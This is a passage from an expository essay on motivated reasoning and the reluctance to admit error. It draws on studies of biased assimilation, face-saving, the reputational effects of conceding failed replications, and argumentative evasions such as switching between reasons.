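| Two | 20% | 50% |
| Three | 6% | 33% |

The difference is easy to miss after one criticism, and she can truthfully say that she has taken it into account. But after three criticisms, she still thinks the programme has a one in three chance of working, when she should think it almost certainly won't.

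She can become more confident even when the support and criticism she reads are equally strong. Suppose she reads a favourable study with a likelihood ratio of 4, which she counts in full, and an equally strong criticism, which she discounts to a ratio of 2. The two should cancel out and leave her at 80 percent, but her odds rise to 8 to 1, or 89 percent. A sceptic who began at 20 percent and discounted the favourable study in the same way would fall to 11 percent. Each item moved both people in the right direction, yet they ended up further apart. This resembles what Lord's students reported when they had seen only the results.

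### How often criticism backfires

In the model, a criticism can make someone more confident in the criticized belief only if *w* is below zero. That would be a backfire effect, in which evidence against a belief strengthens it. For example, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported in 2010 that some conservatives became more likely to believe Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction after reading a correction of that claim.

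The effect has been very hard to find since then. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,000 people and found none that reliably backfired. Guess and Coppock looked for a backlash in three experiments, including the one on the death penalty, and did not find it. In *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996), Deanna Kuhn and Joseph Lao found that some people became more extreme after reading mixed evidence, but not many. They also pointed out that some apparent polarization comes from people who had no firm opinion before and are still forming one.

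A critic therefore has little reason to stay silent for fear of entrenching a mistake. But in most of these experiments, people read a text about politics alone, rather than hearing their own work criticized in front of colleagues. Backfire may be more common when people are criticized that way, though the experiments provide no evidence that it is.

### Judging evidence as a member of a group

The researcher had a personal stake in her programme, but people can be just as partial about questions in which they have none, such as whether a handgun ban reduces crime. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, explains this by identity-protective cognition, which means judging evidence so as to stay in good standing with a group one belongs to. One person's opinion about climate change has no noticeable effect on the climate, but it could greatly affect how her friends and colleagues treat her if they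 all hold the opposite opinion. She may therefore benefit from being wrong along with her group, even though everyone loses if enough people reason like this.

In Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, Kahan argues that such motives can unconsciously steer slow, systematic analysis as well as gut reactions. If so, people who are good at analysis might be better at reaching the conclusions their group prefers. Kahan and his colleagues tested this idea, which they called motivated numeracy, with 1,111 American adults. Some of them saw these results from an invented trial of a skin cream:

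| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

About 75 percent of those who used the cream improved, compared with 84 percent of those who didn't. At a glance the cream still seems to work, because 223, the number of users who improved, is by far the largest number in the table. For other participants, the researchers swapped the column headings so that the cream did work. Others saw the same numbers presented as results from cities that had or had not banned people from carrying concealed handguns, and where crime had fallen or risen.

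"Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government", by Dan Kahan and colleagues, reports an experiment in which people used a table of numbers to judge either whether a skin cream worked or whether a ban on carrying concealed handguns reduced crime. People who were good with numbers did better on the skin cream question. On the gun ban question, their skill helped mainly when the right answer suited their politics. Among people with low numeracy, those whose side the data supported were 25 percentage points more likely to get the answer right than those whose side it contradicted. Among people with high numeracy, the gap was 45 points. Kahan argues that numerate people work through the proportions when the obvious answer is unwelcome, and stop at the obvious answer when they like it.

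Later studies have not supported the claim about numeracy. In 2021 Emil Persson and colleagues published a preregistered replication, for which they had committed to their analysis in advance, and found no clear evidence that numerate people were more biased. In 2023 Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand reported no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large, representative American sample. Pennycook, Bago and McPhetres argue instead, in *Science beliefs, political ideology, and cognitive sophistication*, that basic science knowledge and reasoning skill generally make people more likely to accept scientific findings.

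These failed replications leave open whether people favour evidence that suits their side. *At Least Bias is Bipartisan* (Ditto, 2018) combined many experiments on that question and found an average correlation of 0.245 between how well information suited people's politics and how favourably they judged it. The correlation was almost the same for liberals (0.235) and conservatives (0.255). A correlation of that size accounts for about 6 percent of the variation in people's judgements, so politics usually affects those judgements but rarely determines them completely.

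### When the critic is an outsider

People also judge criticism of their group partly by who makes it. In 2002 the psychologist Matthew Hornsey and colleagues had Australian students read the same remarks describing Australians as racist, attributed to either an Australian or a foreigner. The students agreed less with the remarks and thought worse of the speaker when they believed the speaker was a foreigner. Hornsey calls this the intergroup sensitivity effect.

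Hornsey and Armin Imani found that students received a foreigner's criticism of Australia no better when the critic was described as having lived there for years. The students' view of the critic's motives seemed to matter more than how much the critic knew about the country. They were readier to believe that a fellow Australian cared about Australia and wanted to improve it.

If an economist asks the tutoring researcher about the waiting list, the researcher may similarly suspect that economists look down on education research. That suspicion might be a fair reason to doubt the economist's overall verdict on the researcher's field, but it has no bearing on the scores of the children on the waiting list, which she can look up herself. A critic's motives are useful evidence when a listener has to take the critic's word for something, as the Australian students largely did, and much less useful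 when she can check the point.

### People who see themselves as being on the right side

The philosophers Audrey Yap and Jonathan Ichikawa argue that people can be least willing to accept criticism when it appeals to their own ideals. They start from the philosopher José Medina's idea of "needing not to know". People sometimes have a motive to stay ignorant of something because knowing it would disturb a self-image they value. The more they value that image, the stronger the motive. Someone who occasionally plays the guitar may cheerfully accept that she plays badly, but be upset to learn that her colleagues think she is lazy.

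Opposing racism is central to how a committed anti-racist sees herself, so being told that she has done something racist threatens her more than it would an indifferent person. One way to avoid the criticism is to exaggerate it. If she hears "that remark was racist" as "you are a racist", she can sincerely deny it, and the remark itself is no longer discussed.

Yap and Ichikawa add that people who campaign for a cause often face unfair attacks and rightly learn to fend them off. Since fair criticism can feel like an unfair attack, they may use the same defences against both.

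In 1981 the writer bell hooks joined a graduate class on feminist theory. The reading list had nothing by Black, Native American, Hispanic or Asian women. When hooks objected, white students became so hostile that she found it hard to attend. One of them later wrote to apologise. The student had noticed that she was always the one to answer hooks, usually to contradict her, and often about matters unrelated to racism. She thought her hidden logic had been that if she could prove hooks wrong about one thing, hooks might not be right about anything. Critics seldom get such direct evidence of a motive, though this student was reconstructing her motives afterwards.

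The argument explains how a sincere commitment could make someone harder to correct, but it can't establish that she needed correcting. Some of Yap and Ichikawa's other examples are current political disputes in which the people they call defensive think the criticism is mistaken. Their critics also see themselves as on the right side, so their commitment could make them harder to correct too.

### The same results without a motive

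In 2020 Tappin, Pennycook and Rand argued that standard experiments on politically motivated reasoning often can't show that a motive caused the result. Researchers can randomly assign which study a participant reads, but not what the participant already thinks. Ditto, Celniker and colleagues explain in *Partisan Bias in Political Judgment* (2024) that partisans' beliefs and desires usually agree. For example, a study that finds no benefit from a gun ban is both unwelcome and surprising to someone who supports the ban, and people have good reason to be suspicious of surprising results.

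A simple calculation shows how much surprise alone can affect people's judgment of a study. Suppose two people hear of a new study that found tutoring does nothing. Beforehand, one was 95 percent confident that tutoring works and the other 20 percent, and neither cares which answer is true. Both think the study is equally likely to be sound or worthless. A sound study gets the right answer 90 percent of the time, and a worthless one 50 percent.

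By the rules of probability, the believer should now put the chance that the study is sound at 22 percent, and the sceptic should put it at 60 percent. They disagree because the believer has strong grounds to think the result is false, and a sound study would rarely reach a false result. If Lord had asked them to rate the study, their ratings would have resembled those of his students.

Both should still move towards the finding. It had a 30 percent chance of appearing if tutoring works and 70 percent if it doesn't, so each should multiply their odds by three sevenths. The believer falls from 95 to 89 percent and the sceptic from 20 to about 10. They disagree about the study's quality but change their minds in parallel, as the participants in Guess and Coppock's study did. In *Misperceptions About Perceptual Bias*, Gerber and Green (1999) had used a formal model to work out when apparent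 bias is consistent with Bayesian learning.

Benoît and Dubra (2016) argue in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization* that attitudes can polarize even when people evaluate the evidence without bias. Suppose schools with more tutoring are reported to have lower maths scores. A reader who thinks that head teachers chose tutoring at random will take this as evidence against tutoring. Another reader, who knows that only the worst schools bought it, may be pleasantly surprised that their scores are not even lower.

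The discounting model has the same weakness. An observer who sees the tutoring researcher's confidence fall from 80 percent to 67 percent can't tell whether she judged the likelihood ratio to be one quarter and gave it half its weight, or sincerely judged it to be one half.

Trust in sources is another possible explanation, since most people have to rely on others for facts about crime or vaccines. *Facts Over Partisanship* (2025) describes an experiment in which partisans at first gave more weight to information from their own side. When they received feedback about who had been right, they learned to trust the reliable sources regardless of party. Paying them for accuracy made no difference, which suggests that they already wanted to be accurate. But they learned less well when they were less certain how reliable the sources were, and outside the laboratory people seldom get clear feedback.

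### Separating beliefs from wishes

Some experiments find effects that are hard to explain without a motive. Kunda had men and women read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who drank a lot of coffee found it less convincing than women who drank little. If heavy coffee drinkers just had different beliefs about caffeine, the men should have shown the same difference, but they did not. Among women, the difference appeared only when the article described the risks as serious.

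Jared Celniker and Ditto measured beliefs and preferences separately in 2024, in work related to Celniker (2022), *Blinding Evaluations of Scientific Evidence Reveals and Reduces Partisan Biases*. They asked people whether they thought a policy was effective and whether they supported it, then had them judge the methods of an invented study. Only some of them knew what the study had found. People who don't know the result can't favour it, so comparing the two groups shows how much the result affects people's view of the methods. Prior beliefs and preferences both contributed to this effect.

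Another approach is to change people's motives without changing their beliefs. *When Beliefs Yield* reports evidence that biased assimilation and resistance to persuasion come partly from people's wish to maintain their identity.

This evidence is not conclusive. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, note that people may believe a policy works because they want it, or want it because they believe it works, so asking about both may not show which caused which. They think bias probably comes from a mixture of both. Tappin and colleagues argued that most experiments can't isolate an effect of motives, but they did not claim that there is none. A critic in a seminar has less evidence than the experimenters, because she has only one reply to judge from and no comparison group.

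### What remains unsettled

Researchers also disagree about when motives affect how people handle information. According to Hutmacher and colleagues, people remember information they agree with only slightly better on average, and the effect varies a lot between studies. People prefer to read things they agree with, but they sometimes study the other side closely to rebut it. The same motive could explain both habits, so these results are hard to interpret. The clearest evidence concerns how people evaluate information once they have it.

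It is uncertain whether people merely think harder about unwelcome evidence, as Ditto believes, or apply different rules to it, as Kunda's account suggests. They may well do both. Some researchers argue that people have no control over the final step, in which they adjust their confidence. If so, people can bias their assessment of the evidence but can't choose how confident to be afterwards. In the discounting model, they would misjudge the likelihood ratio and then use it correctly.

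Researchers also have no agreed standard for an unbiased response, and experiments may be unable to supply one. On a Bayesian view, a person with good grounds for a belief should be warier of evidence against it. On another view, people should judge a study's methods without regard to its conclusion. Hutmacher and colleagues add that the Bayesian defence holds only to the extent that the earlier evidence was good. If the tutoring researcher became confident by listening only to admirers, her confidence does not justify discounting the evidence from the waiting list.

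Some studies find that asking people to think harder makes them fairer, others find that it helps them defend what they already believe, and many find no clear effect. Hutmacher, Altenmüller and Winter (2025), in *Cure or curse?*, suggest that the effect depends on a person's main goal. An extra hour with the data should help the researcher notice what she missed if she mainly wants to know whether tutoring works, but if her main goal is to save the programme, she may spend the hour finding better objections to the waiting list.

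Kunda suspected in 1990 that people who fear the consequences of being wrong might put their extra effort into justifying what they hope is true. She called for experiments that set the goal of being accurate against the goal of reaching a desired conclusion. In June 2025 Hutmacher, Altenmüller and Winter knew of no study that had measured or varied people's goals as well as their effort and then tested how the two combine.

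## Why people refuse to admit error in front of others

Suppose the tutoring researcher spends that extra hour examining the data honestly and concludes that her colleague was right about the waiting list. She still has to decide whether to say so at next week's seminar, where everyone, including her, has a public image to protect.

### What each person stands to lose

Goffman argues in *Interaction Ritual* (1967) that people take a "line" in every encounter, a pattern of words and behaviour that conveys how they see the situation and themselves. For example, a researcher presenting a study at a seminar may take the line that she is a competent evaluator with favourable results on tutoring. She keeps face as long as what emerges at the seminar fits that line. She is in "wrong face" if something emerges that she cannot reconcile with it, such as a comparison she should have made.

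People usually let each other's claims stand. Goffman attributes this to the expectation that people will protect their own standing and spare the feelings of others. As a result, people build on what others have claimed. By the end of the first seminar, the organiser may have praised the researcher's programme, a student may have planned a thesis on it, and the head teacher may have asked what it costs. If the researcher then withdraws her claim, she upsets their plans as well as her own.

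Consideration for people's feelings protects important people more than others. Goffman cites an account of the British civil service in which a senior official explained that the importance of feelings depends on whose they are. When the public interest required it, officials could remove a junior clerk without regard to his feelings, but they gave great weight to the feelings of a permanent secretary, the head of a department. If seminars work the same way, the most senior researchers may hear the fewest corrections.

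The linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson developed Goffman's idea into a theory of politeness. They divided face into two wishes (HEC Paris, 2023). Positive face is the wish to be liked and to have others approve of one's opinions, and negative face is the wish to act without others imposing. A face-threatening act is anything that may damage either kind of face, in the speaker or the listener. Criticism is a standard example, and *On the Function of Hedging Devices in Negatively Polite Discourse* (Wilamová, 2005) describes how speakers soften it with hedges.

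In the seminar, the colleague threatens the researcher's positive face by disagreeing with her and her negative face by obliging her to answer on the spot. He also risks his own face, because he will look careless if his objection is wrong and may look unkind if it is right. If she concedes, she threatens her own positive face. The reference publisher EBSCO notes that people sometimes do this deliberately, by apologising or confessing, because the benefits often outweigh the loss. According to eLanguages' teaching page *Social interaction and face*, people who apologise are also asking the other person to accept the apology, and may be refused.

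Tact can prevent only some of the damage. In *Two phenomena behind the terminology of face*, Lacroix (2023) points out that scholars use "losing face" both when others think less of a person for something they did and when somebody conveys an unwelcome attitude to them, for example by rejecting their opinion. The colleague can soften the attitude he conveys by choosing his words well, but the audience will still see that the researcher left out the waiting list, so even a very polite objection can be humiliating.

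By admitting the error at the seminar, the researcher would risk the good opinion of everyone there, including people who may later judge her grant applications, whereas if the colleague had emailed her, she would have risked only one person's. Goffman adds that people fear losing face partly because others may take it as a sign that they can disregard their feelings in future. People have less reason to fear humiliation in front of those they never expect to meet again, but the researcher will see most of this audience next week.

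### Going on the record

People find it harder to change a judgement once they have recorded it. Deutsch and Gerard tested this with 101 students at New York University in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955). The students had the easy task of saying which of three lines was as long as a given line, but the other participants appeared to agree on a wrong answer in 12 of every 18 rounds. Each student did 18 rounds with the lines in view and 18 from memory, and so had 24 chances to repeat the others' error.

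In one version, the students sat behind partitions and saw the others' answers only as lights on a panel, which the experimenters secretly controlled. Some wrote down their own judgement before they saw the lights.

| What students did before seeing the others' answers | Average number of errors that followed the others |
|---|---|
| Wrote nothing | 5.92 |
| Wrote on a pad that they wiped clean after each round | 3.90 |
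| Wrote on an unsigned sheet that they later threw away | 1.37 |
| Wrote on a signed sheet for the experimenter | 1.38 |

The unsigned sheet worked as well as the signed one, although nobody was going to collect it. Deutsch and Gerard suspected that students who wrote in permanent ink felt as if others could see their answers. The erasable pad had a weaker effect, which suggests that people also hold themselves to what they have written when no one else will know. Each group had only 11 to 13 students, so the figures are rough.

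The students who stuck to their answers were right, and Deutsch and Gerard took this as a sign that groups can help their members think independently. The same commitment might also make people stick to a mistake, but the experiment did not test that. Like the students who signed their sheets, the tutoring researcher has gone on record, but her colleague has offered her evidence, whereas the students saw only other people's answers.

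An audience can also push people to give in. When Deutsch and Gerard told another set of students that they were on a team and that the most accurate teams would win theatre tickets, the average number of errors rose from 5.92 to 12.47. Seven of the 15 students in this condition mentioned feeling obliged to the others. If the seminar clearly sides with the colleague, the researcher might concede a point even when she is right about it.

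### What people gain by refusing

Refusing to admit error can also feel good. *Refusing to apologize can have psychological benefits* (Okimoto, Wenzel and Hedrick, 2013) studied people who had wronged someone. According to GBH's *Why Not Apologizing Makes You Feel Better* (2013), the researchers surveyed 228 Americans, most of whom recalled fairly trivial offences, though a few recalled crimes such as theft.

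Scientific American's *The Advantages of Not Saying You Are Sorry* describes two studies. In one, people remembered an occasion when they had apologised, refused to apologise or done nothing. Those who had apologised and those who had refused both felt better about themselves and truer to themselves than those who had done nothing. Those who had refused felt the most powerful. In the other study, people recalled an offence and then drafted an email apologising for it, drafted one refusing to apologise, or wrote nothing. People who drafted either kind of email felt more powerful and more consistent than those who wrote nothing.

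The studies give a weaker case for refusing to apologise than their title suggests, because apologising helped too. Okimoto told GBH that refusing made people feel better than an apology would have, but only in some cases. SorryWatch's *Apology research roundup* objects that people are good at justifying whatever they did, and that nobody can know how those who refused would have felt if they had apologised. This is a good objection to the study of remembered occasions. It has less force against the email study, which randomly assigned what each participant wrote, but those participants only drafted a message and did not have to deal with the victim's reply.

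Apologising for hurting someone also differs from admitting that a claim was wrong. But the researcher might similarly feel in control and true to herself if she stood by her programme. She would feel this straight away, while any penalty for being wrong would come later, if at all.

A critic who demands an admission may make it harder to give. *Say You're Sorry*, which reports four studies with 869 people in total, found that when a victim asked people to apologise, they felt angrier and less powerful and were more inclined to avoid the victim. The victims felt better for having asked.

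### Persuading oneself

If the researcher refuses to admit the error, she will need arguments to defend herself, and she may come to believe them. This effect is usually hard to study because most people argue for what they already believe. Competitive debating avoids the problem because the organisers assign sides at random. In *Self-Persuasion* (2021), Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions. The debaters learned the motion and their side, had 15 minutes to prepare without looking anything up, and filled in a survey just before speaking.

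One motion was that the European Union's introduction of freedom of movement was regrettable. In a survey, debaters estimated how likely it was that more than 35 percent of British people in a 2018 poll thought the Schengen area, Europe's zone without border checks, had more disadvantages than advantages for their country. They also estimated the chance that the side in favour of the motion would win most of the debates in other rooms. They could win money for accurate answers to both questions, which gave them a reason to report what they really thought. They also divided some money between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion.

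Before the debaters knew their sides, the two groups gave the same average answers to factual questions. After 15 minutes of preparation, their answers differed by 7 percentage points, with each side more inclined to believe the facts that suited it. Their estimates of the chance that the side in favour would win other debates also differed, by 6 points. Their donations did not yet clearly differ.

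Then both sides heard each other's arguments for about an hour. The gap on the facts narrowed only to about 5 points, the gap on who would win widened to about 8, and a small gap in donations appeared. The debaters had taken in the opposing case, since they counted more arguments for the other side than before. At the two online competitions, the researchers offered some teams a prize for accurate answers ten times as large as the one they offered other teams, but this made no clear difference.

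These effects are small. Both sides seem to have moved by about the same amount, so a typical debater's beliefs about the facts shifted by three or four points. In standardised terms, the effects were about a fifth as large as the average in laboratory studies. More experienced debaters showed less bias about facts, but they were just as overconfident about their side's chances.

Schwardmann and colleagues found that part of the effect came from how debaters prepared. They mostly looked for arguments for their own side and then seem not to have allowed for this when they judged the question. The tutoring researcher could do the same if she spent a week collecting reasons to distrust the waiting list and then noticed how many she had. She has more time to persuade herself than the debaters did, though she also has data she can check. Her refusal could therefore start as a way to save face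 and become sincere. It might also become more convincing, because judges gave higher scores to debaters whose beliefs happened to fit their assigned side.

### The choice for someone who cares only about reputation

A speaker who thought only of her reputation would compare two losses. If she admits the error, she pays for it now. If she refuses, she pays only if someone exposes the error later, but she probably pays more, because she will then look stubborn as well as mistaken. She refuses when

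expected loss from admitting > chance of exposure × loss if exposed

Suppose a person who refuses to admit an error has a 50 percent chance of being exposed, and would lose 10 points of reputation if she were. By refusing, she loses 5 points on average. If she expects to lose 6 by admitting the error, she refuses. But if she would actually lose only 3, refusing is a mistake, and she loses 2 points more on average than if she had admitted it.

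A better estimate of how many points she would lose by admitting the error would change her decision only if exposure were likely enough. If the chance of exposure were 20 percent, she would lose 2 points on average by refusing, so she would refuse even if she knew that she would lose 3 by admitting it. Stefan Schmukle was in this position with his finger-length study, because nobody else knew about his other three correlations. A scientist like him may well protect his reputation better by staying silent.

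The rule also leaves out the satisfaction that people in Okimoto's studies got from refusing. If feeling in control is worth 3 points to the tutoring researcher, giving it up raises her total loss from admitting the error from 3 points to 6. She would then refuse at a 50 percent chance of exposure, even if she understood the effect on her reputation perfectly. And the rule treats a refusal as harmless unless someone proves her wrong, but the audience may think less of her immediately.

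### Do people overestimate the cost?

In *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*, Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015) asked 281 published scientists, mostly psychologists, to imagine that another laboratory had twice failed to replicate a finding and had blogged that it was probably false. Participants were randomly assigned to imagine either a finding of their own that they were proud of or another scientist's finding. They then imagined that the original scientist had either written online "it looks like I was wrong about the effect" or written that they still thought it was real.

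Participants rated the damage on 15 items, which covered matters such as questionable research practices and whether people would still want to collaborate with the scientist.

| Average rating (1 to 5, higher is worse) | Admitted error | Did not admit it |
|---|---|---|
| Own finding: overall damage expected | 2.85 | 2.90 |
| Another scientist's finding: overall damage | 2.09 | 2.38 |
| Own finding: suspicion of other work expected | 3.04 | 2.86 |
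| Another scientist's finding: suspicion of other work | 2.05 | 2.27 |

Scientists in a study by Fetterman and Sassenberg thought better of another scientist who admitted an error than of one who did not. They also expected a failed replication to damage their own reputations much more than it would lower their opinion of someone else. The researchers conclude that scientists overestimate the harm to their reputations.

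The speaker in the example overestimates the damage from admitting an error, but scientists who imagined their own case expected about the same damage whether or not they admitted it. They seem to have overestimated the damage from the failed replication itself, which they would suffer either way. Suspicion of their other work was a partial exception, because they expected an admission to increase it, while those who judged another scientist were, if anything, more suspicious after a refusal.

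Even the general overestimate is open to doubt. Participants who imagined their own case rated what "other scientists" would think, while those who judged somebody else rated what they themselves would think. Most people probably like to believe they would be fair. If scientists are harsher in practice than they say they would be, those who expected harsh treatment may have been right.

In Retraction Watch's *Having non-replicable data may not hurt your rep, says study*, Fetterman cautioned that the study can't show that a failed replication does no harm, because the situations were hypothetical and nobody rated the scientist before the failure. Many participants also heard about the study on Twitter, where scientists may have been keener on replication than their colleagues elsewhere. He and Sassenberg had found clearer signs that people misjudge how others will see an admission of error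 in unpublished studies with a colleague, in which participants imagined a heated argument at a work meeting. People seemed to expect that admitting they were wrong would hurt them, but observers thought better of those who did.

*Scientists’ Reputations Are Based on Getting It Right, Not Being Right* (Ebersole, Axt and Nosek, 2016) surveyed 4,786 American adults, 428 undergraduates and 313 psychology researchers. Participants read that "Researcher X" had published an interesting result, and rated X's ability and ethics. They then rated X again after each of several possible developments.

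In one study, adults rated a researcher, X, who had published a result. They thought somewhat less of X when another researcher failed to replicate the result, especially if X criticised the replication. But they thought more of X than they had at the start if X agreed that the result might be wrong, or ran a follow-up study to find out why the results differed. Ratings also rose when X failed to replicate the result and published the failure, by 0.44 standard deviations for ethics and 0.26 for ability. If X dismissed the failure instead, they fell by 0.29 and 0.34 respectively.

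X was rated worst after moving on to other topics without following up the result, which lowered ratings of ability by 0.50 standard deviations and of ethics by 0.40. The tutoring researcher would do something similar by quietly dropping her programme from the next grant application. The undergraduates and researchers mostly agreed with the adults, but the researchers were more forgiving of a scientist who moved on.

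Fetterman and a colleague later tested the public's reaction in five experiments, published in 2025, with a total of 2,420 Americans. Participants read an invented news article about a professor of psychology or medicine whose finding another scientist had failed to replicate. Depending on the version, the professor said the finding seemed to be wrong, insisted that the effect was real, or declined to comment. In the last experiment, the third version instead stated that nobody had contacted the professor.

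Three of the experiments measured trust, and in each, people most trusted the professor who admitted the error. In the last one, they had less trust in a professor who refused to admit it than in one whom nobody had asked. The results for research funding were weaker. In one experiment, people showed more support for funding a professor who admitted the error than for one who declined to comment, but no more than for one who refused to admit it. In another, support did not differ.

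An admission by the professor did not reliably change people's trust in science, psychology or medicine. In the last experiment, it slightly reduced their support for funding science in general, compared with the article in which nobody had contacted the professor. *No harm in being self-corrective* similarly reports that researchers who criticise their own work seem more trustworthy to the public, but that evidence on whether reforms increase trust in science is mixed.

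Together these studies are fairly good evidence that people prefer an admission to a flat refusal once they have heard that a finding failed to replicate. But in the two sets of experiments by Fetterman and his colleagues, the scientists who refused gave no reasons. A scientist who explained what was wrong with the replication might be judged much more favourably, and Ebersole and colleagues suggest that criticising a replication might not hurt a scientist's reputation if the replicators had a conflict of interest.

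None of these studies followed anyone's career. A 2013 paper that Retraction Watch mentions comes closer. It found that scientists who came forward to retract their own work saw no drop in citations. That is encouraging, but steady citations don't show that their jobs were unaffected, and scientists who come forward may have had better reputations to begin with.

When LeBel and Campbell twice failed to reproduce one of the psychologist Matthew Vess's effects, the journal's editor invited him to write a rejoinder. He declined, saying that he was dismayed by the result but that they had interpreted it fairly and the journal was right to publish it. Ebersole and colleagues find it hard to imagine that this harmed his reputation. They are probably right, though they did not check.

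### When people reward consistency

There is also evidence that sticking to a position can help a scientist's career. Ebersole and colleagues asked participants to compare a scientist who produces boring but certain results with one who produces exciting but uncertain ones. Researchers tended to call the scientist with boring results better and more ethical, but by wide margins they expected the other to get a job, keep it and win more acclaim. A hiring committee may admire a researcher who checks and corrects her own results and still appoint someone else.

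Onlookers can also be less generous than the critic. Fetterman and Sassenberg describe studies from the 1970s in which Robert Cialdini and colleagues found that onlookers judged people more harshly if they admitted being wrong in a brief argument, while the person who had won the argument judged them more favourably. Fetterman and Sassenberg point out that these people conceded without defending their position, so the onlookers may have disliked how easily they gave in. But almost everyone at a seminar is an onlooker, so the researcher could lose some of the audience's respect even if she gains her colleague's.

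In 1976 the psychologist Barry Staw had business students decide how much money to give a struggling division of a company. They gave more if they had chosen to back the division themselves than if someone else had made that choice. Psychologists call this pattern escalation of commitment. In 1980 Staw and Jerry Ross found that people gave the highest ratings to an administrator who stuck to one policy through early failures until it worked. A manager who expects such praise has a reason to stick with a failing policy.

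Findings on public figures are mixed. Henderson and colleagues reported in 2025 that people rated politicians who admitted being wrong as more competent than those who refused, whatever the raters' own politics. But work by Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner in 2020 suggests that trust in science fell when scientists revised their COVID-19 projections in light of new evidence.

Some of these results may differ because the audiences knew different things. In the replication scenarios, people had already read that the finding had failed, so a scientist who refused to admit it looked evasive. People judging Staw and Ross's administrator knew that the administrator had turned out to be right, so persistence looked like good judgement. If so, the tutoring researcher will gain most from conceding once the seminar already believes her colleague. An admission would be more useful to the audience while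 they still can't tell who is right, but she would then have more reason to refuse to concede.

Outside experiments, it is hard to tell whether people are punished for admitting what they did or for doing it. Scientific American gives the example of Paula Deen, a television cook who admitted using a racial slur and apologised. The Food Network ended her contract, and sponsors including Walmart and Home Depot dropped her. The magazine presents this as a consequence of her admission, but the companies may have been reacting to the slur, and they might have dropped her even if she had denied using it.

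## Ways of not acknowledging a criticism

If the tutoring researcher decides not to admit her mistake, then when her colleague brings up the waiting list again, she could change the subject, question his motives, or agree with him and carry on as before. Whether she has evaded his criticism depends on what response she owed him.

### What a debater owes

In 1970 the philosopher Charles Hamblin proposed tracking an argument with a commitment store for each side, a running record of what that side has committed itself to. Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe developed the idea in *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995). When the researcher asserts that her programme works, the claim goes into her store and stays there until she retracts it, even if she privately doubts it.

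In Walton and Krabbe's system, speakers must defend their assertions if challenged. They can also grant something the other side has said, which they don't have to defend but the other side may use against them. *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy* argues that debaters may hold opponents to the consequences of their commitments without sharing those commitments, although such an argument has limited value as proof.

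Walton and Krabbe let people retract statements, but retracting one may require retracting others. If the researcher retracts the claim that tutoring helped most of the children, she can't go on saying that it helped all of them.

Pragma-dialectics, a theory of argument that Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst developed in Amsterdam, adds a rule about how a discussion should end. A speaker who fails to defend a claim must retract it, and a critic must drop their doubts if the speaker defends it conclusively. Retracting a claim doesn't mean accepting the opposite. If the researcher can't show that her programme works, her colleague is not entitled to conclude that it does nothing.

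The rule is hard to apply in a seminar, where nobody referees and the two sides may disagree about whether a defence has failed. Acknowledgement is due sooner than concession and requires less. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Logical Rudeness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that people should acknowledge when an objection counts against their argument, even if they have not yet conceded. A researcher who is reluctant to grant even that should keep defending the point under attack.

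### Switching reasons and switching back

Yudkowsky's main example comes from a real conversation with somebody who claimed to be five years from building human-level AI but was doing nothing to make it safe. This person argued that all AIs would automatically be ethical. When that argument became hard to defend, the person said the safety problem was clearly too hard anyway, and when that also became hard to defend, went back to the first argument.

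The tutoring researcher could do the same. In the table, X is her claim that the programme works. Y is the claim that the children's improvement over the year is good evidence for X, and Z is the claim that the teachers' high ratings of the tutored children are good evidence for X.

| Move | What the speaker does | Researcher's store | Colleague's store |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The researcher asserts X and gives Y as her reason. | X, Y | empty |
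| 2 | The colleague objects that children on the waiting list improved about as much (P). | X, Y | P |
| 3 | The researcher says nothing about P and brings up the teachers' ratings (Z). | X, Y, Z | P |
| 4 | The colleague objects that the teachers knew which children had been tutored and expected them to do better (Q). | X, Y, Z | P, Q |
| 5 | The researcher says nothing about Q and points out that the children did improve over the year (Y). | X, Y, Z | P, Q |

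The researcher should have acknowledged her colleague's objection at move 3. She could have disputed it, for example by arguing that the waiting list was too short for her to learn anything from it. Or she could have said, "That's a fair point about the waiting list, but the teachers' ratings also support the programme." At move 5, she should have answered him about the teachers and also about the waiting list, which she still hadn't addressed.

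Suppose both objections are sound and she acknowledges them. At move 3 she grants P and retracts Y, which leaves X and Z as her own claims. At move 5 she grants Q and retracts Z. She now has no reason to support X, so she has to find another one or make a concession about the programme itself. If she switches instead, she never reaches that point, because she never retracts a claim.

It is fine to have two reasons, or to rely on one after losing the other. At move 3 the audience can't tell whether she has given up on the year's improvement or is only putting it aside. They learn that she only put it aside when she uses it again at move 5 as if nobody had objected.

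Switching between reasons can mislead people who are listening in good faith. Suppose the head teacher starts undecided, at odds of 1 to 1, and thinks that each reason, if it holds up, doubles the odds that the programme works. If both hold up, she should be at 4 to 1, or 80 percent. If both fail, she should go back to 50 percent. But each time the researcher switches, the head teacher's attention moves to a reason that nobody is currently attacking. She may therefore stay at 2 to 1, or 67 percent, however long the discussion lasts.

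### Avoiding, discrediting or shrinking a criticism

Several writers have tried to classify such moves. The term "logical rudeness" comes from the philosopher Peter Suber, whose paper of that name (1987) focuses on theories that give their supporters a reason not to answer critics. Yudkowsky widened the term to cover moves that need no such theory, including switching between reasons.

In *Disruption, self-presentation and defensive tactics at the threshold of learning* (2020), the psychologist Alex Gillespie compares defensive tactics to an immune system with three layers, ordered by how far a criticism gets. People can avoid a disruptive idea, deny that it is legitimate, or limit its impact once they have let it in. Gillespie studies what people say and do, rather than the unconscious defences that earlier researchers looked for, so anyone present can check whether a tactic occurred.

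**Avoiding.** The simplest way to avoid a criticism is to say nothing. Someone who has to reply can try to end the discussion. *Conversation Halters*, another of Yudkowsky's posts, lists ten ways to do this, such as saying that nobody can ever know the answer or that one person's opinion is as good as another's. The researcher might remark that no one really understands why children learn, which would make her colleague look arrogant if he brought up the waiting list again. Yudkowsky accepts that people sometimes run out of time, but thinks they should say so plainly.

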